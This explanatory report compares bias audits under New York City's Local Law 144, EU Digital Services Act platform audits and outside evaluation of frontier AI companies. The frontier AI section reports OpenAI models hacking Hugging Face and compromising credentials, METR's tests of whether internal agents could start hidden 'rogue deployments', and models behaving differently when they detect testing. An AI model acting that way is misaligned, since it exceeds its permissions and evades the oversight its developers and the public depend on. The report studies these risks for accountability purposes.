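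In some audits, the auditor generated candidates' scores with a standard programming function that picks any number in a range with equal probability, so the scores had nothing to do with how the tool would assess a person. If an auditor gives random scores to enough fictional men and women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1 for any tool. In another audit, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Such an audit can meet the law's requirements without providing any evidence about the tool.

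### What missing data can hide

Applicants don't always state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor must report how many applicants have missing information but leaves them out of the ratios. DCWP forbids auditors to infer race or sex with software, whereas Meta's system for correcting housing ads estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

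Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and there are *x* applicants of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected every applicant whose group is unknown, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest selection rate of any group gives a range for the impact ratio. The table shows this calculation for an invented group of 200 known applicants, 90 of whom the tool selected, with 60 applicants of unknown group and a highest selection rate of 0.5.

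| Assumption about the 60 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the published figures do | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group, and the tool rejected them | 90/260 = 0.35 | 0.69 |
| All belong to the group, and the tool selected them | 150/260 = 0.58 | 1.15 |

The data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15, so the published 0.90 is less reassuring than it looks. The upper figure exceeds 1 because the calculation holds the other groups' selection rates fixed. If the ratio really were 1.15, this group would have the highest selection rate, and the audit would have to compare the other groups with it.

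Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8. This calculation is deliberately extreme, because it assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, which is unlikely. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, if the group makes up 40% of known applicants, it would gain 24 of the 60 unknown applicants. The lower limit would be 90/224 = 0.40, for an impact ratio of 0.80. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower limits in the real audits were below 0.8.

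The milder assumption may be too optimistic. The researchers' review of earlier work suggested that people who withhold their race or sex probably differ from those who disclose it. If one group is more reluctant to answer, perhaps because its members expect discrimination, it will be overrepresented among applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

Auditors could narrow the range by also reporting how many unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool selected 30 of the 60 unknown applicants in the example, the worst case for the group is that only the 30 rejected applicants belong to it. Its selection rate is then 90/230 and its impact ratio is 0.78. In the best case, only the 30 selected applicants belong to it, so the rate is 120/230 and the ratio is 1.04. This range is about half as wide as the original, and the auditor needs no further information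 about anyone's race.

### Why a missing audit proves little

When an employer's website has no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one but considers it exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because the small number of published audits is not enough to show that employers are violating the law.

A second year of data did not help much. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit each year while an employer uses the tool. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, decided that they did not need an audit, or published one that the researchers missed. Even the matched reports did not always identify the version of the tool. If a group's impact ratio rose, the vendor might have improved the software,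 or the auditor might have used different data.

The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick favourable data or obey only the letter of the rules.

### State auditors check the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the report called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect strict enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

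DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, several of which could belong to one company. The potential violations concerned the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, the quality of the audits and how the companies had published them. Neither review could show how many other companies had ignored the law, because both covered only companies that had published audits.

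When DCWP staff judged potential violations, they didn't use the agency's formal workbook for such investigations or seek the help available from the city's technology office. The agency mostly waited for complaints. The state's auditors tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

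Complaints would be a poor measure of compliance even if every call got through. In its guide, DCWP asks people who complain for the tool's name and type and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants who get no notice of a tool will rarely know that it exists, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more thorough reviews with help from the technology office, and checks that employers repeat their audits every year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to commit to investigating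 all the potential violations that the state's auditors had found.

Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025) had told a City Council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. The agency had therefore put education first. Her testimony explains the weak enforcement, but it does less to support the claim that most employers complied, because DCWP had hardly looked for violations.

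### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive in general. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale names decisions made by algorithms as one of Levine's priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine also wants to apply existing laws to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

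The agency's prominent cases for workers early in the year were about other matters. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency accused of charging job seekers illegal fees, and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay.

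Penalties under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025, and the Comptroller's auditors found that enforcement was rare. It is unclear whether DCWP has since fined any employer under the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law, mentions no amendment to the original rules.

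### A useful first attempt or false comfort?

The law's defenders can point out that some government had to go first. Before 2023, outsiders could rarely see any figures on how hiring software treated different groups. The law produced 116 audits that researchers could compare, and many employers and vendors published unfavorable ratios. It also gave auditing firms practice and exposed problems, such as pooled data and missing applicants, that other lawmakers can now avoid. One commenter on the draft rules said that human recruiters often reject a CV after ten seconds and leave no record to audit.

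The case against the law is that a bad audit can be worse than none, because people may believe it. Some news outlets wrongly reported in 2023 that the law would require companies to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result in green, for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed. Applicants who read such reports, and employers who use them to choose software, will probably trust the tools more than the evidence justifies.

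Both arguments have some merit, but the benefits have gone mainly to researchers who could devote hundreds of hours to the work. Readers cannot tell from published audits whether any employer fixed or abandoned a tool because of the audit results, so there is little evidence yet that applicants have benefited.

The defence is most convincing for the decision not to set a pass mark. A strict limit of 0.8 would have penalised some employers for chance results in small groups. It would also have given employers another reason to choose favourable data or declare their tools exempt. But the city could have made a start without accepting random numbers as evidence or letting employers overwrite old audits.

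Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, that the agency publish all the audits in one place, and that auditors measure gaps at the cutoffs employers actually use. The city could do all this without deciding which impact ratio is acceptable. But DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the department plans to change between July 2026 and June 2027, includes nothing on hiring tools.

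## The European Union: yearly audits of the largest online platforms

New York City lets employers judge whether they need an audit, but in the European Union a regulator decides for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Each designated company must pay for an outside audit at least once a year. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress and Wikipedia. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

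Under Article 37 of the DSA, auditors must check a long list of obligations, several of which concern algorithms. A platform must explain the main factors behind its recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what users see (Article 27). It must offer at least one version that is not based on profiling (Article 38) and keep a public record of its advertisements (Article 39). It must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service (Articles 34 and 35), which include illegal content and harm to elections, human rights, public health and children.

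### The yearly cycle

Suppose a video platform suspects that its recommender shows some teenagers one dieting video after another. Under the DSA, the case would go through five steps.

1. The platform assesses how likely and how severe the harm is, and how its recommender contributes to it.
2. It chooses countermeasures, such as limiting how many similar videos appear in a row.
3. An outside auditor checks whether the assessment was diligent and whether the countermeasures work, partly by comparing the risk before and after.
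4. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to write a reply, called an audit implementation report. It must describe what it will do, or justify its refusal and propose an alternative.
5. The platform publishes the risk assessment, the countermeasures, the audit and its reply. It has three months from the end of the audit, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and may remove confidential information.

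The public gets this information late. The audit of the Play app store that Google (2025) published covers June 2024 to May 2025, and platforms released that year's reports around the end of November. A fault from June 2024 could therefore take about a year and a half to become public.

### Rules for the auditors

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit is commissioned, although the DSA calls it independent. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars firms that have recently done non-audit work for the platform on the matters to be audited. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

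*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules. A firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do the DSA audit, but a firm that helped design the platform's compliance procedures may not. The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff and computer systems, and may not influence the choice of methods or samples. The audit report includes their contract as an annex. The platform checks the auditor's expertise, because the EU does not accredit DSA auditors.

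Auditors must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. They always test the platform's internal controls (its procedures for complying with the law) and analyse whether it met each duty. They are required to test the algorithms directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. For example, to check a feed that supposedly uses no profiling, an auditor could give two test accounts very different viewing histories, turn off personalisation on both, and see whether their feeds still differ.

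For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or criticises the benchmarks by which the platform measures its own compliance.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would get a negative overall opinion about 95% of the time. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

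### One duty at X

The first audit of the social network X, FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), was unusually critical. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the audit's conclusions on systemic risk.

FTI checked X's risk assessment against Article 34(2), which requires a platform to examine how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It found basic gaps in all four areas. X told the auditors that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not give them the document.

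FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a countermeasure. Under the policy, X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to also consider that leaving the posts up could increase the risk.

FTI gave negative conclusions on this duty and on X's countermeasures. The first conclusion did not require measuring how much harm X's recommender caused, because a platform that has not examined its recommender has broken Article 34(2) whatever the recommender does. This makes the conclusion easy to defend, but users learn little from it about how dangerous the service is.

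X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It said the Commission was still investigating, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second audit, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on duties under investigation. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and other EU rules on auditing require periodic changes. But the switch left X without a negative conclusion on systemic risk, although it had rejected FTI's advice on fixing the problem.

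### Two full rounds and part of a third

Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19. All the reports except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second round, a year later.

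KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the fullest comparison of the two rounds, though the firm has an interest in how people see these audits. The analysis covers 23 reports from the second round. Two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published theirs by December 2025. Nineteen of the 23 overall opinions were negative, about the same share as in the first round. Among conclusions on individual duties, the negative share fell from 11% to 6% and the positive share rose from 72% to 79%.

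The fall in negative conclusions may overstate how much platforms improved. KPMG's shares for the three kinds of conclusion add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If 11 of 100 conclusions are negative one year, and auditors decline to judge five of those 11 duties the next, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95) with no other change. X's negative conclusions on systemic risk disappeared this way. Four platforms also had their first audits in the second round, so the two rounds covered different sets of platforms.

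The results differed greatly between duties, as these figures from KPMG's comparison show.

| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided, and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
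| Take effective countermeasures (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Auditors were much more willing to fail platforms on notices than on risk. They can check whether a notice went out on time with the required information, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a platform has properly assessed a risk to elections. The table therefore does not show that platforms handle systemic risks better than complaints.

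The results for recommenders were good, but Article 27 requires a platform to explain its recommender, so a platform can pass even if its recommendations are harmful. Some auditors still commented that platforms gave too little detail on how much weight each factor carries.

Auditors also graded platforms in different ways. In Google Play's report, some negative conclusions mean "partial compliance", and some of those faults had already been fixed. X's overall opinion in the second round was negative because of the number of European Commission investigations, even though KPMG reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. That result is hard to explain, because under the Commission's rules an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations.

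The third round was still incomplete when Scott and Jahangir (2026) published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December. A platform may not change even when an auditor repeats a clear negative conclusion. FTI had judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument.

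ChatGPT's first audit is due around December 2027. The rules give a newly designated service four months before the audited period starts, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start.

### What the Commission found on the same duties

Unlike an auditor, the Commission can order a company to change its practices and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's DSA fines had reached €870 million by December 2026, according to *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026).

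The largest fine was €550 million, for AliExpress in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the marketplace had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. One fault was that it had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress plans to appeal (DW, 2026). KPMG, AliExpress's auditor in the first round, had reached no conclusion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating.

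Facebook and Instagram's auditor also declined to judge whether they had met their systemic risk duties in 2024. In 2026 the Commission made two preliminary findings against their owner, Meta. One was that Meta had failed to identify and reduce the risk of children under 13 using the services (SCL, *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of DSA*, 2026). The other was that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of features such as infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

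In the cases where the Commission later found breaches, auditors had declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating. These cases therefore do not show whether auditors' favourable conclusions are reliable. There is also little sign that audits prompt enforcement. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, before any platform had published a DSA audit.

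That case led to the first DSA fine, €120 million in December 2025. X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were verified, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had also broken the rules on its advertising repository and on researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the repository's search features and response time (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

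X had rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk but agreed to changes after the fine. The recommendations and the fine concerned different duties, and improving a repository is probably easier than redesigning a recommender. Still, the contrast suggests that a platform has little reason to follow an audit unless it expects the regulator to act. X is challenging the fine in court with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

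### Who defines the risk?

Critics argue that auditors let platforms choose the standards they were judged by. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for failing to set proper criteria, doing little testing, examining systemic risks superficially and being reluctant to judge recommender systems. Albert found that most auditors in the first round checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched each risk to a countermeasure. When auditors did recommend changes, they usually asked for clearer policies or better records.

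In an invented example, a platform aims to review 80% of reports about dangerous products within five days. The auditor finds that the platform reviewed 82% in time and concludes that it complied. If most buyers receive the product within three days, a five-day target is far too lax, but the platform has still met it.

The rules partly encourage this. Auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform gives them. If the platform meets those benchmarks but the auditor has remarks on them, the auditor should choose "positive with comments". But the rules also require auditors to judge whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are effective. In the example, an auditor who took this requirement seriously would ask how many dangerous products reached buyers before anyone reviewed them.

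A platform can also leave its own role out of its description of a risk. X is under investigation over sexual images of people that its AI system, Grok, allegedly generated without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, according to Scott and Jahangir.

The auditors reply that they have no settled benchmarks. The duties on systemic risk are new, and neither the courts nor the Commission has said how much risk to elections or mental health is too much. An auditor who invents a threshold may be substituting their own opinion for the law. KPMG attributes the many comments on these duties to their broad and subjective wording, and wants more guidance.

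The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold many conclusions on duties under investigation because the Commission may have important evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them, and notes that another researcher, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the law allows such refusals.

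The lack of benchmarks justifies caution about the size of a risk, but it doesn't justify saying nothing. FTI could establish without any threshold that X had skipped required parts of its assessment. The argument about unseen evidence would justify silence about any platform, since a regulator might hold such evidence whether or not it has opened a case. If auditors stay silent whenever the Commission investigates, the public goes years without their judgement on the duties most in doubt.

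In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies compared their own practices with them in their 2026 risk assessments. The guidelines give auditors a benchmark that the platforms did not write, but they do not ensure that platforms comply. Pornhub, for example, still rejected site-wide age checks.

On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation for its review of the DSA. The review will also consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement. Scott warns that such a short consultation could become a formality.

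### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 gives researchers a way to check platforms without being hired by them. They can ask for data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and share counts. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A national regulator checks their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their plans for keeping the data secure, then sends the request to the platform.

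Access to a platform's internal records could help vetted researchers answer questions that are hard to answer with outside-in audits. The researchers who tested Facebook's ad delivery could measure it only for ads they had bought themselves. A vetted researcher might be able to study how a platform delivers thousands of ads bought by other advertisers. But the platform still supplies the data, and the researcher has to trust that they are complete.

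The detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, so it is too early to judge them. KPMG found that platforms had prepared procedures but received no requests during the second audit round.

Platforms have a longer and worse record on giving researchers access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), X prevented researchers from collecting such data independently, and its application process was full of obstacles. The Commission fined X partly for this on 5 December 2025. In the audit round that platforms had just published, no auditor gave a negative conclusion on any part of Article 40, so counting only negative conclusions would not have revealed the breach. Auditors reached no conclusion on public data access in 24% of cases.

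### The AI Act lets most companies assess themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most high-risk uses, Article 43 lets providers do the assessment themselves.

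The provider checks its quality management procedures and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that the system's design matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the system first, though authorities can later demand the documents and order corrections. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, but doesn't have to repeat it every year.

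There are two main exceptions. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that procedure.

A company could therefore sell hiring software in Paris based on its own assessment, while an employer using the same software in New York might need an outside bias audit. The European assessment covers much more than impact ratios, but applicants cannot read an outside auditor's findings.

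These requirements were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

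## Frontier AI companies: outside assessment of models and safety practices

The EU's AI Act lets most companies that sell high-risk systems assess those systems themselves. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, also do most of their own safety testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations the cards cited were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' cards, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

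The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that companies bring in outsiders to confirm their results, add independence or supply expertise. It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate".

Research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research carry out some of these evaluations, as do governments. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute measures abilities that may pose risks, to give governments evidence about how safe the models are.

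According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many early evaluations treated a model as a chatbot and sent it questions as a user would. But companies now also use models as agents that carry out long tasks, often inside the company that built them, where no customer or outside researcher can observe them.

### METR's pilot at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

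Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, and to the unedited reasoning they write before answering. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also drew on published research and a separate exercise that embedded red-team testers at Anthropic.

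METR organised the evidence around what harm the agents could do, whether they might attempt it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly resistant to security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier contracts. They still had considerable influence over it:

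- A company could leave the pilot without any public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- It could remove or anonymise confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if METR judged it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.
- It received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to comments.

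METR said that, apart from any redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though they had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The companies' right to withdraw silently could distort the results more than the redactions could. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after reading a worrying private report about itself, the public would still have seen only four names and might have thought the industry safer than it was.

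METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its summary of the pilot mentions no changes that companies made because of the findings.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation can show whether a model is able to write working code for a cyberattack. An auditor of the company also needs to know whether it ran the tests it promised, tested the version customers received, and delayed the release when the results were bad.

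OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face and compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company arranged for METR to assess how the models had behaved.

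An evaluation before the incident might have shown that the models could carry out such a hack, but not how long OpenAI would take to notice. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that, months earlier, OpenAI had not heeded staff concerns about the models' cybersecurity. To check an allegation like that, an auditor would have to read internal messages and question the people involved.

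Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as using confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They give four reasons why an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company:

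- The company may have other models that are riskier, such as internal versions with wider permissions.
- It may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as one of many steps in an automated task.
- The product may be secure while the company's internal storage is not. A thief who copied the model could run it without the product's safeguards.

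The auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and its decision-making. A gap in the records of computing use could mean that the company has trained a model it did not disclose, or that it does not know what its staff are doing.

### Four levels of assurance

How confident an auditor can be depends on how long the audit lasts and what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers. The conclusions in the table paraphrase their examples.

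| Level | Duration | Access | Conclusion the auditor could draw | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
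| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety and incident records; interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this product | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records reveal no secret run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
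| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

The level describes confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. At the two lower levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but must assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

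In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make both possible in 2027.

METR's pilot was closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. It lasted a month and relied heavily on what the companies told METR, though it covered their internal use of AI more broadly than an AAL-1 audit of a single system would.

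Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. Some of these researchers have an interest in the proposal because they work at organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

### Is black-box access enough?

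In their 2024 paper, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because the auditor can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor sends a model *n* randomly chosen requests and none of them produces a dangerous answer. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

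A model that gives 10,000 harmless answers in testing could still have a true failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, ten million similar requests a day would produce 3,000 dangerous answers. Attackers can do more damage than this suggests because they search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

White-box access lets auditors use a model's internals to search for flaws. They can also lightly retrain the model to see what someone who stole it, or a determined user, could make it do. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a reassuring result from a black-box test is harder to trust.

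Black-box access can still be enough to prove a danger. If an evaluator gets a model to produce a working attack on a bank's software, the evaluator doesn't need to see the model's internals to know it is capable of this. The argument of Casper and colleagues is strongest against a company's claim that its model is safe because outsiders found nothing wrong. White-box access has limits too. A model's internals contain no record of which worrying test results managers discussed before a launch, so Casper and colleagues also ask for documentary access.

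Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders so much access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists intellectual property theft, manipulation of models and their use as weapons by adversaries among the dangers. Thieves could also target an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier AI companies.

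Other industries have ways to protect secrets during a review. When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" may read the seller's secrets but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could protect a company's secrets by working on its premises or on devices it monitors. A secure testing environment can also keep the company from watching the auditor's tests and preparing its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

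The danger of leaks is a good reason to control how auditors handle a model's internals, but a weaker reason to withhold meeting notes or test logs, which they could read in a locked room.

### How companies responded to evaluations

Better access will achieve little if companies ignore the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of what companies had done in response to evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

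| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and public company response | 154 (86%) |

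To count as a response, a measure had to be specific and documented by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings led to such a response. Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on public policy and found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

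Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings that make up the 86% figure. A company may fix a fault quietly, perhaps to avoid publicising a weakness that attackers could use against other models, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true share with a response would be 57% instead of 14%. The study also covers only published reports, so it leaves out faults that evaluators reported in confidence and companies fixed before anyone else heard of them.

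There could also be an error in the other direction, because a company may credit an outside evaluator for a safeguard it was already planning. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, but much weaker evidence of how often companies do act.

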